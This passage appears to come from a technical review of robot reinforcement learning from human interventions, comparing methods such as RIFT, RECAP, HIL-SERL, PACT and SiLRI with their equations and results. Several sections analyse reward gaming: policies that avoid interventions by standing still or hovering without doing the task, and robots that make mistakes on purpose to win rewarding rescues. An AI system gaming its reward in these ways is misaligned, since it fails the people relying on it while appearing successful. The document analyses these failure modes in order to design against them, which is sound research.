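One person supervised a Franka robot arm's training on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. The robot started with a few demonstrations and received a task reward only for success. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Its policies also averaged 90% more successes per 1,000 steps. But the shirt and peg tests had only ten trials each, so one trial changes the success rate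 by ten percentage points and the smaller gaps are weak evidence. Because there was only one supervisor, it is also unclear how much the results depend on the person.

In the two-armed tasks, the robot started from a large pretrained policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained this policy further on 25 demonstrations of each task and then left it unchanged, while Q-OIL trained a smaller policy that added corrections to the large policy's movements. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and put the bottle in. In the other, it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and pour the beans into a beaker.

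The comparison method, called BC+RL, used the same imitation term and reinforcement learning but no bonus. It is exactly what remains of Q-OIL when b = 0, so this is a direct test of what the bonus adds:

| | Q-OIL | BC+RL |
|---|---|---|
| Bag: complete successes | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Bag: takeovers during training | 17 | 36 |
| Bag: training steps under human control | 18.1% | 25.2% |
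| Coffee: complete successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Coffee: training steps under human control | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The coffee result could easily be chance, since two equally good policies would differ by at least this much in about 18% of such tests. The bag result is far too large to be chance in testing, but it appears to come from one training run per method, so luck during training could explain some of it. Both methods did much better than the pretrained policy on the first part of each task, and the difference between them came in the harder second part.

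The takeover figures are more relevant to the problem of provoked takeovers. If the bonus had rewarded mistakes, the supervisor should have needed to intervene more often with Q-OIL than without a bonus, but the supervisor controlled fewer steps with Q-OIL in both tasks. The bonus may still have rewarded some mistakes, because a policy that learns faster also needs less help, which could hide the effect. If so, the effect was too small to cancel the benefit of faster learning.

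### Labelling corrections as good without rewarding them

A method can also favour human actions without building that preference into the reward or the critic. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence did this in *π\*0.6* (2025) with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Their method, RECAP, uses a task reward of −1 for every step before the end of a run, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing. A value function V learns to predict the total reward still to come, which in a successful run is minus the number of steps left.

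RECAP uses V to judge each action in the data by its *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse things went over the next N steps than V predicted:

A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where n = N and oₜ is what the robot observes at step t. If A is above a threshold, the action gets the label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input, by minimising

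−log π(a | o) − α log π(a | I, o)

where I is the label and α sets the weight of the second term. The policy learns what both good and bad actions look like, and when the robot is deployed, the label is always positive.

RECAP makes an exception for human corrections and labels all of them positive, whatever their advantage. Suppose V predicts that the robot needs 30 more steps to finish folding a shirt, but the supervisor takes over and needs 50. The estimated advantage of the correction may well be negative, yet RECAP trains the policy to treat it as a good action. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections. They add that an interruption is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle things such as overall speed. In the conference version of *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) compare the rule to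 DAgger's treatment of expert actions and say they chose it deliberately, although V could have supplied the labels. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adopts the same rule for humanoid robots in shops.

The positive label gives the robot no reason to provoke a takeover, because V never receives that label. The mistake before the takeover gets its own label, based on its estimated advantage. However, RECAP has a weaker form of the problem that EGPO had with its task reward. V learns from complete runs, including the parts a person controlled. If the supervisor rescues the robot after a mistake and the run succeeds, the mistake adds only the penalty for the extra steps. Without the rescue, it might have led to the large penalty for failure. V can therefore underestimate how bad the mistake is for a robot working alone. RECAP reduces this risk by always collecting some runs without human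 help.

The unassisted runs also improved performance. Two rounds of training on the robot's own attempts at folding T-shirts, without any corrections, raised successful folds per hour by 50%. A model trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse at folding shirts and shorts than one also trained on the robot's own runs. For box assembly, each round used 600 unassisted runs and 360 with takeovers, and the final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at folding and at labelling the box. None of these results isolates the effect of labelling every correction positive. Amin and colleagues call the rule a practical choice that may not be the best one, and leave systematic tests of it to future work.

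## Why a policy can avoid every intervention and still fail the task

When a penalty for interventions is the only reward, the delivery robot gets the best possible score, 0, both for taking the safe route and for standing still. An algorithm that learns to stand still has therefore found an optimal policy for that reward.

Pronovost and colleagues argue that learning from penalties alone is under-specified in this way unless the interventions are highly informative. To define "informative" precisely, they represent each policy as a point in space. The supervisor's interventions determine a region of that space, and policies within it may differ a lot or a little in how well they do the real task.

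### A policy as a point in space

The coordinates of the point record where the policy spends its time. The *visitation distribution* of a policy π has one entry for each state s and action a:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here P is the probability that a robot following π is in state s at step t and takes action a. Earlier steps count more, as they do in the return, and the factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that waits at the fork forever has an entry of 1 for waiting at the fork and 0 for everything else. A robot on the safe route has 0.1 for its first move, 0.09 for its second, 0.081 for its third, and so on. After ten moves, about 0.35 remains for the time at the door.

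The expected intervention rate is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and φ is the supervisor's intervention strategy. Since φ stays the same whatever the robot does, the rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates, which makes it linear in d. Suppose the supervisor always intervenes at the robot's second move on the short route. If the robot always goes that way, that move has an entry of 0.09, and so the rate is 0.09. If the robot tosses a coin at the start of each run and stands still on tails, the entry and the rate both halve.

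The intervention rate and the task return are both linear in the policy's visitation distribution. The intervention rate is not linear in the policy's action probabilities. For example, if the robot makes each of those two moves with probability p and otherwise turns back for good, the chance of an intervention is p².

Not every set of entries is possible, because the robot can't spend time at the door without spending time on the way there. The time in each state has to match the time that flows into it:

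Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and the last sum covers every state s′ and action a′ that could lead there. These equations are linear, and no entry can be negative. With finitely many states and actions, the solutions form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape like a cube but usually with many more dimensions.

A linear function on a polytope has its lowest value at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side. Similarly, the part of a cube closest to a table below it can be a corner, an edge or a side, depending on how the cube is tilted. Each of these is a *face*, and Pronovost and colleagues call the set of policies with the lowest intervention rate the *minimal-intervention face*. All the policies on it have the same rate, so penalizing interventions gives no reason to prefer one over another. For the delivery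 robot, the face contains the safe route, standing still and every mixture of the two.

The argument assumes that the robot can follow any policy, including random ones. A neural network of limited size can't represent every policy, so the set of points it can reach may not be a polytope. For this reason, Pronovost and colleagues present the geometry as an idealisation.

### How much the interventions reveal about the task

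Pronovost and colleagues measure informativeness by the largest difference in true task reward between two policies on the face:

max Σ [ d(s, a) − d′(s, a) ] r*(s, a)

Here d and d′ can be any two points on the face, and r* is the true reward. A small value means the interventions are informative, because all policies that avoid them do the task about equally well. The delivery robot's safe route has a return of 0.387 and standing still has a return of 0, so the spread is 0.387 in return, or 0.039 in the formula's units, which include the factor 1 − γ.

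If a supervisor corrects every deviation from the best policy, the face contains only one point and the spread is 0. The supervisor would intervene at every step if the robot stood still. If the supervisor only prevents one bad action in one state, the face contains every policy that never takes that action there, including policies that never get near that state. Avoiding interventions then guarantees that the robot avoids that one error, but not that it does anything useful.

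Frequent interventions are not necessarily informative. If the delivery robot's supervisor also stopped it whenever it drove onto the grass, those interventions would rule out many more policies, but the spread would still be 0.387. To reduce the spread, they would have to rule out standing still, or at least long waits.

The measure has two drawbacks. It depends on the true reward, which we assume is unknown, so nobody can calculate it from an intervention log. It also measures the worst case, so one useless policy on the face makes the spread large, even if a learning algorithm would be unlikely to find that policy.

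Pronovost and colleagues write that earlier methods assume, without saying so, that interventions are informative. This is a little unfair to Luo and colleagues, who say that the supervisor's choice of when to intervene must correlate with how poor the policy is. But a supervisor who guards a ledge meets that condition, since every intervention follows a bad action, and the policy can still fail through bad actions that draw no intervention, such as waiting forever. Luo and colleagues' bound on lost reward rules out such actions by assuming that the supervisor objects to any action that is worse by more than a set amount.

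### What RLIF optimises once interventions stop

The penalty scores all policies that avoid intervention equally, so something else in the algorithm has to break the tie. In RLIF, which gives −1 for the step before a takeover and 0 otherwise, a preference for varied actions breaks it. Luo and colleagues' algorithm builds on soft actor-critic, a *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning method that adds a bonus for the *entropy*, or randomness, of the policy's choices. The bonus encourages exploration and is unrelated to the task.

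Pronovost and colleagues study the case where the weight of this bonus, ω, shrinks towards 0, so that avoiding interventions takes priority and the bonus only breaks ties. They assume that at least one policy avoids all interventions. Removing every action that makes an intervention unavoidable leaves a smaller environment in which interventions cannot happen. As ω approaches 0, RLIF amounts to maximum-entropy learning in this smaller environment with zero reward everywhere.

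With this objective, the delivery robot should keep its actions as varied as it can, so it would probably wander around rather than stand still. If the run ends at the door, arriving is a slight disadvantage because the robot then stops earning the bonus. If ω is large, the bonus may push the robot into so many random actions that it draws more interventions than it did before training.

### Using the prior policy to break the tie

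A robot that already has a prior policy, π₀, can break the tie by staying close to it. The usual measure of distance between policies is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which in state s is

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

It is 0 if the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows as π favours actions that π₀ rarely takes. Splitting the logarithm shows what a penalty on this distance adds to the objective:

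−D(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a | s) log π₀(a | s) − Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The last term, including its minus sign, is the entropy bonus again. The first term is the average of log π₀(a | s) over the robot's actions, and it works like a reward. This reward is close to 0 for actions that the prior almost always takes and a large negative number for actions that it rarely takes.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as ω shrinks, the result is maximum-entropy learning in the smaller environment with the reward log π₀(a | s). RLIF is the special case in which the prior π₀ chooses every action equally often. The reward is then the same everywhere, so it gives no information about the task.

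Suppose that the delivery robot's prior moves along the safe route with probability 0.9 at each step and stands still with probability 0.1. The two policies that tied under the penalty now have different costs, again with γ = 0.9:

| Policy | Divergence per step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still forever | −log 0.1 = 2.30 | 2.30 / 0.1 = 23.0 |
| Drive to the door in ten steps | −log 0.9 = 0.105 | 0.105 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 = 0.69 |

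Neither policy draws interventions, so the delivery scores better for any positive ω. However, the robot gets the lowest possible penalty, zero, by copying the prior exactly, which takes about eleven steps on average. It keeps the prior's pointless pauses because nobody intervenes to correct them.

The prior can also break the tie in favor of a policy that fails the task. If the prior assigns probability 0.9 to standing still and 0.1 to moving, the penalty is 1.05 for standing still forever and 15.0 for the ten-step route.

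### The RIFT algorithm

Pronovost and colleagues turn this into a method called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π ‖ π₀) ) ]

where the divergence is the one in state sₜ. The method needs only emergency stops:

1. Run the current policy until the supervisor stops it or the run ends.
2. Store every step, with a reward of −1 if the supervisor intervened and 0 if not.
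3. After enough runs, update the policy on all the stored data.
4. Repeat until the policy is good enough.

The update uses *Residual Q-Learning*, which Li, Tang and colleagues published in 2023 for adding a new reward to a trained policy without knowing the reward behind it. With RIFT's penalty as the new reward, the critic and policy satisfy

Q(s, a) = −φ(s, a) + γ E [ V(s′) ]

V(s) = ω log Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / ω )

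π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / ω )

The second line replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a soft maximum that gives more weight to actions that are more likely under the prior. If no action can lead to an intervention, every Q-value is 0 and the policy equals the prior. If an action leads to one immediate intervention and no others, its Q-value is −1, and its weight in the policy is multiplied by exp(−1/ω). For ω = 0.1 this factor is about 0.00005, so the robot almost never takes the action. For ω = 100 it is 0.99, so the intervention has almost no effect on the policy.

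Although the run stops at an intervention, RIFT calculates the target as if the run had continued, so the flagged action gets −1 + γV(s′) rather than −1. SAILR instead counted no reward after the intervention. Pronovost and colleagues also tried ending the run in the calculation, with every intervention reward set to 0. The policy should have stayed close to the prior, but it still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the run early removes all later terms from the objective, and this effect outweighed the pull towards the prior.

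Saunders and colleagues' scheme used the value of s′, so a good state after the intervention could make up for the penalty. This can't happen under RIFT's equations because V is never above 0.

### What the guarantee covers

For any positive ω, the best policy under RIFT's objective receives no more interventions than the prior, and strictly fewer unless the prior already has the lowest possible rate. The prior's distance from itself is 0, so its total penalty is just its intervention penalty. The best policy's total penalty can't be higher, and its distance from the prior can't be negative, so its intervention penalty can't be higher either.

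The guarantee covers interventions but not task performance, so a robot could draw fewer interventions than its prior policy yet deliver fewer parcels. The guarantee also applies to the exact optimum, which a neural network may not reach.

Pronovost and colleagues also give a condition under which a penalty brings the robot closer to an expert. They measure closeness by how well the robot's action probabilities match the expert's in the states that the expert visits. To a first approximation, adding a small penalty −φ improves the match if

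Σ φ(s, a) [ d_robot(s, a) − d_expert(s, a) ] > 0

The left side is the robot's intervention rate minus the expert's. Interventions therefore bring the robot closer to the expert as long as it triggers more of them than the expert would. If both rates are 0, the left side is 0 and the penalty gives no direction for improvement. A robot that avoids interventions by standing still can therefore do so indefinitely, however much its behaviour differs from the expert's.

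### The lander that would not land

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down gently. In one setting, the supervisor intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. A policy could avoid intervention by landing well or by staying away from the ground. The policy trained with RLIF learned to stay away, while the one trained with RIFT landed.

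In theory, a gentle landing and hovering should earn the same return under RLIF, but training probably favours hovering because the policy acts partly at random while it learns. A random error near the ground can make the craft descend too fast, while the same error high up brings no penalty. The same bias could affect any robot that has to work close to a hazard.

For the wider experiments, Pronovost and colleagues trained an expert with the true reward and cloned its demonstrations to obtain priors of different quality. The expert also served as the simulated supervisor, intervening when the value of the agent's action was below that of its own by more than a threshold. Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor used the same rule but also made random mistakes, which this one did not. On the lander, where a score of 200 counts as a success, Pronovost and colleagues used thresholds of 1, 3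 and 5. They tested all trained policies without the supervisor.

RLIF did well with the strictest threshold. As the threshold rose, the supervisor intervened less and RLIF got worse, but RIFT still improved on the prior. RIFT had the higher success rate at every threshold, and its advantage was largest where the interventions were least informative.

Pronovost and colleagues chose the three thresholds by looking at how well RLIF performed, so RLIF's decline across them is partly built in. The more informative result is that RIFT didn't decline with it. Their RLIF was RIFT with ω set to 0. The supervisor only stopped the run, so this version had no corrective actions to learn from, unlike the one Luo and colleagues tested. The comparison shows what the prior adds to a penalty for emergency stops, but not how RLIF would perform with takeovers.

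Results were similar on two other simulated robots. On the half-cheetah, RIFT earned more task reward than either the prior or RLIF at thresholds of 5 and 10. It also improved the policy on a two-legged walker, even when RLIF's poor performance suggested that the interventions contained very little information about the task.

### How strongly to follow the prior

The prior needed more weight (ω) when the interventions were less informative. On the half-cheetah, ω = 0.001 worked best with the strict supervisor and ω = 0.01 with the lenient one. Performance stayed close to its best when ω varied within a range of one or two orders of magnitude. On the walker, ω = 0.01 was best, but ω = 1 still worked well. On the lander, the policy stayed close to the prior and did not improve when ω was 100.

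These numbers look tiny, but they are misleading because of how the researchers represented the prior. Its original action probabilities made training unstable, and performance could collapse even without any penalty. They replaced them with a narrow bell curve around the prior's preferred action, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The cost of choosing a instead of the preferred action a₀ is then

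ω ‖a − a₀‖² / (2 × 0.05²)

which for ω = 0.001 equals 0.2 ‖a − a₀‖². Each engine setting on the lander ranges from −1 to 1. If one setting differs from the prior's by 1, this costs 0.2 at every step, so five such steps cost about as much as an intervention. The prior was therefore doing much more than breaking ties, and the theorem about a vanishing ω describes these runs only loosely.

Choosing ω also requires some measure of success. The intervention rate can't be that measure, because a lander that just hovers also has a low intervention rate. Pronovost and colleagues had the true reward for their tests. On a real robot without a reward function, a person could count how many test runs succeed. Because a wide range of ω values works well, testing a few might be enough.

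### Real supervisors

All these supervisors were programs with access to an expert's values. Training on the lander took 2.5 million steps, which would be about 69 hours of supervision at ten steps per second, so RIFT would need to learn far faster to be practical with a human supervisor.

People's interventions may be more informative than those of a supervisor who guards against a single hazard. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of eight people, participants tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. Such a supervisor would soon intervene if the delivery robot stood still. However, these interventions depend on the last several steps, so a strategy φ(s, a) can represent them only if the state includes recent history.

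More informative interventions don't guarantee fast learning. In an experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the available steps. The experiment did not include RIFT, so it is unclear whether a prior would have helped.

### Priors that add nothing

RIFT also needs a prior that contains information about the task that the interventions don't provide. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by training a prior on the intervention penalty alone. It landed successfully about half the time, roughly as often as the main experiment's prior, which was cloned from demonstrations of the task. But RIFT gained no meaningful advantage over RLIF from the penalty-trained prior, whereas the cloned prior had helped a lot.

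Staying close to a prior with random network weights gave worse results than ignoring it, even at ω = 0.001. If a robot has no useful prior but someone can write a task reward, that reward can be used instead to choose among the policies that avoid every intervention.

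## Combining intervention signals with a task reward

A task reward and an intervention penalty are in different units, so a designer who adds them must decide how much task reward to subtract for each intervention.

The usual way is to subtract a fixed amount λ for each intervention, so that the robot maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] − λ E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ]

where rₜ is the task reward and cₜ is 1 if an intervention happens at step t and 0 otherwise. The alternative is a hard limit C, like the one EGPO set on its supervisor's share of the driving. The robot then maximises the task reward alone, subject to

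E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ C

A limit is often easier to choose than λ, because a designer can decide how much help is acceptable without knowing how much task reward an intervention is worth.

### When being stopped is cheaper than finishing

Suppose that each step costs the delivery robot 0.2, to make it hurry, and that it gets nothing extra for arriving. The door is ten steps away, the discount factor is 0.9, and a stop ends the run. Driving to the door costs

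0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 1.30

A robot that gets itself stopped on its first step loses 0.2 for that step plus the penalty λ. If λ is below 1.10, being stopped at once gives a higher return than finishing, because the stop also ends the per-step deductions.

Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022), in *ReIL*, give a general rule for avoiding this. Their method ends the backup at a takeover, as SAILR does, and replaces the task reward for that step with a constant r_int, chosen so that

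r_int < min R(s, a) / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the value of earning the worst possible task reward forever, which is −0.2 / 0.1 = −2 in the example. The rule is stricter than a ten-step journey requires because it has to cover journeys of any length.

The constant doesn't have to be negative. In one test, an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart earned 1 for every step, including the one that led to a takeover. With γ = 0.99, balancing forever gives a discounted return of 100, so a takeover still deprived the agent of nearly all the reward it could have earned.

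Parnichkun and colleagues conclude that any action leading to an intervention is now worth less than any action that avoids one. This is true if the intervention follows immediately, but if it comes many steps later, discounting shrinks the loss, as in Wagener and colleagues' example with delayed blocks.

ReIL also copies the supervisor's corrections, and the pole experiment suggests that this mattered more than the reward rule. ReIL succeeded in all 20 runs, with an average of 271 supervised steps. Without the copying, it succeeded in three of four runs and needed 979 supervised steps. HG-DAgger, which only copies, matched the full method. Another version, which subtracted a penalty for each supervised step and let the backup continue, succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, but it also trained its actor differently.

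The critic was more useful on a real wheeled robot. Parnichkun and colleagues trained ReIL and HG-DAgger to avoid obstacles, using the same stored data. ReIL needed 0.27 supervised steps per run, while HG-DAgger needed 1.00 and its steering was nearly three times as jerky.

### When a rescue is faster than doing the task

A takeover that doesn't end the run can make a mistake more rewarding than avoiding it, as HIRL's blocks could at the ledge. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, other steps give 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot can reach the goal alone in twelve steps, doing so is worth 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. If it makes a mistake and the supervisor then drives it to the goal in five steps, the backup can give the mistake a value of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The penalty must therefore exceed about 0.31 to make the mistake less attractive, and it would have to be larger with a more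 skilful supervisor.

A very large penalty causes a different failure, in which the robot does better by standing still than by attempting the route. Suppose one in three attempts at the twelve-step route draws an intervention early in training. Without discounting the penalty, an attempt is worth roughly 0.28 − λ/3, which is negative if λ is above about 0.85. The designer would have to choose a value between 0.31 and 0.85 without knowing either number. Saunders and colleagues could use far larger penalties because their agents always had a safe action available.

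A hard limit still lets the robot benefit from rescues, up to that limit. If C allows a rescue in one run out of five, the best policy makes the mistake on purpose in a fifth of its runs and drives alone in the rest, for an average of 0.34. No fixed λ makes this mixture the only best policy, since being rescued is better whenever λ is below 0.31 and worse whenever it is above. If an algorithm adjusts λ to meet the limit, λ would therefore hover around 0.31. The limit controls how often the supervisor has to step in, but a robot that benefits from rescues will use all the rescues it allows.

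### Keeping credit away from the mistake

The penalty in the last example has to cancel credit that the mistake should not have received. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, try to keep mistakes from receiving that credit in the first place. They train vision-language-action models on runs whose only feedback is whether the run succeeded. Suppose the robot drops a bottle, the operator picks it up, and the robot finishes the task. Labelling every step with the outcome gives the robot credit for dropping the bottle. If the run fails later, the same labelling marks the operator's good correction as a failure.

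Their method, HABC, splits each run wherever control passes between the human and the robot. In a run with interventions, only the robot's final segment gets the outcome label. The human segments never get it, though the robot still imitates them. A run without interventions gets the label throughout.

From the labelled steps, a network learns p(s), the probability of success from state s. A second estimate, V(s), is minus the number of steps left, and HABC trains it on successful segments by either controller. Two differences then show what an action achieved:

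A₁ = z(s′) − z(s)

A₂ = −1 + V(s′) − V(s)

where z is the logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p). A₁ is positive if success became more likely, and A₂ is positive if the action saved more time than it took. The policy copies its own successful steps with the weight

g = 1 + tanh( (1 − p) A₁ + p A₂ )

which lies between 0 and 2. When success is doubtful, the weight depends mainly on the chance of success, and when success is likely, it depends mainly on speed.

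The segment rule removes the false credit, but it leaves the mistake before a takeover unlabeled, so the critic doesn't learn from it that anything went wrong. The critic learns this from other runs instead. The operators helped in only about half of the failing runs and let the others fail, and the runs they let fail are labeled as failures from beginning to end. These labels would be missing in tasks where a failure would be expensive or dangerous.

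Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks that require two arms: zipping a marker into a pouch, standing up a paper bag and putting a bottle in it, and packing three items into a drawstring bag. Training on demonstrations alone gave success rates of 36%, 44% and 12%. HABC reached 60%, 78% and 22%, beating all the competing methods with the same amount of new data. After further rounds, its best versions reached 92%, 88% and 38%, but the competing methods did not get those extra rounds.

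No experiment removes only the segment rule. The closest comparison is with a method that lacked the rule but also had a single critic and discarded roughly three quarters of the robot's own steps. The results therefore support HABC as a whole but do not show how much the false credit had hurt performance.

### HIL-SERL: interventions without a penalty

Many recent robot systems build on HIL-SERL, which gives the intervention flag no reward and no penalty. Jianlan Luo, the first author of *RLIF*, presented it with three colleagues in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025. It trains with RLPD, as RLIF does, and puts a second copy of the human-controlled steps in the buffer that holds the demonstrations. The critic's target is the ordinary one,

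r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

and the actor maximises Q plus an entropy bonus. Interventions help because they lead to successes, which are rare early in training, and because half of each training batch comes from the buffer with the demonstrations.

The trade magazine Tech Briefs reports that robots trained this way learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower with a 100% success rate, and to assemble a computer motherboard within one to two hours.

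With an exact critic, HIL-SERL's robots would not learn to provoke takeovers, even though the method amounts to setting λ = 0 and the example of the fast rescue suggests that they should. The critic's target uses the robot's own next action, π(s′), not the supervisor's, so if the robot would have failed after a mistake, the mistake is worth nothing, even when the supervisor rescues the robot. But the supervisor overrode the robot's next action, so the critic has to extrapolate its value from other examples, and the nearest ones are the supervisor's successful actions.

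*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* measures this error. On five tasks, HIL-SERL's critic overrated the faulty stretches before takeovers by 0.02 to 0.11, compared with the discounted reward the robot then received. That reward includes the benefit of the human's help, so the overestimate was probably larger compared with what the robot would have received alone.

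### Res-HIL: penalties by timing

*Res-HIL* freezes a policy trained on demonstrations and learns a correction, the residual, to add to each of its actions. If t is the last step before a takeover, the method's penalties change the rewards for the last three steps to

r̃ₜ₋ᵢ = rₜ₋ᵢ − 0.05 × 0.6ⁱ for i = 0, 1, 2

The three penalties add up to about 0.1, and only the first two takeovers in a run count. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 2.

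This is far too little to make a fast rescue unattractive. With Res-HIL's discount factor of 0.97, a success five steps away is worth 8.6 and one twelve steps away is worth 6.9, so the penalty would have to exceed about 1.6. The actor has another reason to behave well, however, because it minimises

−Q(s, a_base + a_res) + 0.005 ‖a_res‖² + 0.4 ‖a_res − (a_h − a_base)‖²

where a_base is the frozen policy's action, a_res is the residual and a_h is the human action. The last term applies only to human-controlled steps and trains the residual to reproduce the correction.

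On the easier of two peg-insertion tasks, the full method reached 100% success after eight minutes. Without the copying term, it reached only 20% in half an hour. Without the penalties, it reached 92% and still needed frequent help. The penalties helped without outweighing the reward for success, possibly by giving the critic a signal close to the mistake before the success reward had spread that far back.

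The other tasks were a harder peg insertion, fitting a lid into a vent, and routing a cable with two or three cameras. Res-HIL's final success rates ranged from 88% to 100%. HIL-SERL did about as well on the pegs and reached 84% on the vent, but never completed either version of the cable task. The frozen policy alone succeeded in 46% and 70% of tests on the two cable versions, so much of that gap must come from starting with a policy that can partly do the task.

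### PACT: correcting the critic with a preference

PACT, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, corrects the critic directly. A network trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how much of the task is complete. If its estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, PACT marks the start of a faulty stretch. At the takeover state s_h, it then checks whether the critic wrongly prefers the robot's action a_n to the supervisor's action a_h:

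A = max( Q(s_h, a_n) − Q(s_h, a_h), 0 )

For steps in the faulty stretch, the critic's target becomes

rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁)) − wₜ A

The weight wₜ rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end. A separate loss moves the actor towards a_h and away from a_n.

If the critic already ranks the supervisor's action higher, A is 0 and PACT deducts nothing, even if the critic still overrates the mistake that led to that state. Ranking the actions at the ledge correctly doesn't show how bad it was to drive there.

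The tasks were pressing a toaster handle, inserting a block, picking up a toy banana, moving a toy eggplant to a plate, and transferring a part between pegs. PACT's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and people controlled 32.3% of the training steps with PACT, compared with 47.1% with HIL-SERL. The largest gain was on the peg transfer task, from 10% to 62.5%. In a separate test on block insertion, the success rate after 30 minutes was 90% for the full method, 80% without the actor's loss, and 60% without the correction to the critic.

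PACT's critic instead rated faulty stretches 0.04 to 0.15 below the reward that followed. On four of the five tasks, this gap is larger than HIL-SERL's. But that reward includes the effect of the human's rescue, so the lower values may be closer to what the robot could achieve alone. The measurement therefore doesn't show which critic is more accurate.

### SiLRI and OHP-RL: how far to trust a correction

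Res-HIL and PACT both pull the actor towards the supervisor's action with a fixed strength. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, vary the strength by state. Their method, SiLRI, fits a model to the human actions that gives their average h(s) and their spread u(s) in each state. The robot has to stay close to the average where people act consistently and has more freedom where they don't:

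‖π(s) − h(s)‖ ≤ κ u(s)

where κ sets how loose the limit is. The actor minimises

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + m(s) ‖π(s) − h(s)‖² ] / (1 + m(s))

The multiplier m(s) works like EGPO's penalty for human help, but each state has its own multiplier. It rises where the robot strays too far from the human average and falls towards 0 where the robot is within the limit, so that the task reward dominates there. However, if a supervisor always makes the same mistake, the spread of their actions is small and SiLRI will copy the mistake closely.

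Zhao and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks and ran 15 final test trials on each of four tasks. SiLRI hung a decorative knot on a hook in all 15 trials, HG-DAgger in eight and HIL-SERL in none. SiLRI pushed a T-shaped block into place in ten trials and HIL-SERL in four. On a bin-closing task, a fixed multiplier of 0.5 gave an equally fast start, but performance fell later as more poor corrections entered the data.

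Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, let the critic decide how much a correction should count. They add this loss to the actor's ordinary one:

g(s) ( ‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_n‖ )

It moves the robot's current action a towards the corrective action and away from the overridden one. At takeover states, the gate g(s) learns to match σ( Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a) ), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In other states, the gate learns to output 0.

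The gate is less selective than this suggests, because the critic can reduce the influence of a poor correction but can't remove it. Success earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so Q-values should lie roughly between 0 and 1, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. When the robot's action has become as good as the human's, the target is 0.5, not 0.

Mo and colleagues compared six methods on a Franka arm and tested the final policies without human help:

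| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The gap between OHP-RL and SiLRI on the sandbag task could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer in a further test on that task, where the operator moved the robot away from danger but no longer towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. This fits their designs, since SiLRI tries to reproduce the human action, while OHP-RL also learns from the action the human rejected.

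### Which comparisons are fair

All four studies compare their method with HIL-SERL, but not under equally fair conditions:

| Method compared with HIL-SERL | What was the same | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Res-HIL | Robot, 20 demonstrations, training time, rule for intervening | Res-HIL began with a trained policy |
| PACT | Robot, network design, 20 demonstrations | PACT trained for 63 minutes on average, HIL-SERL for 81 |
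| SiLRI | Robot, network design, training time, operator within each task | Only the learning method, apart from chance differences in the data |
| OHP-RL | Robot and tasks | The way each method uses human data, including some changes to the baselines |

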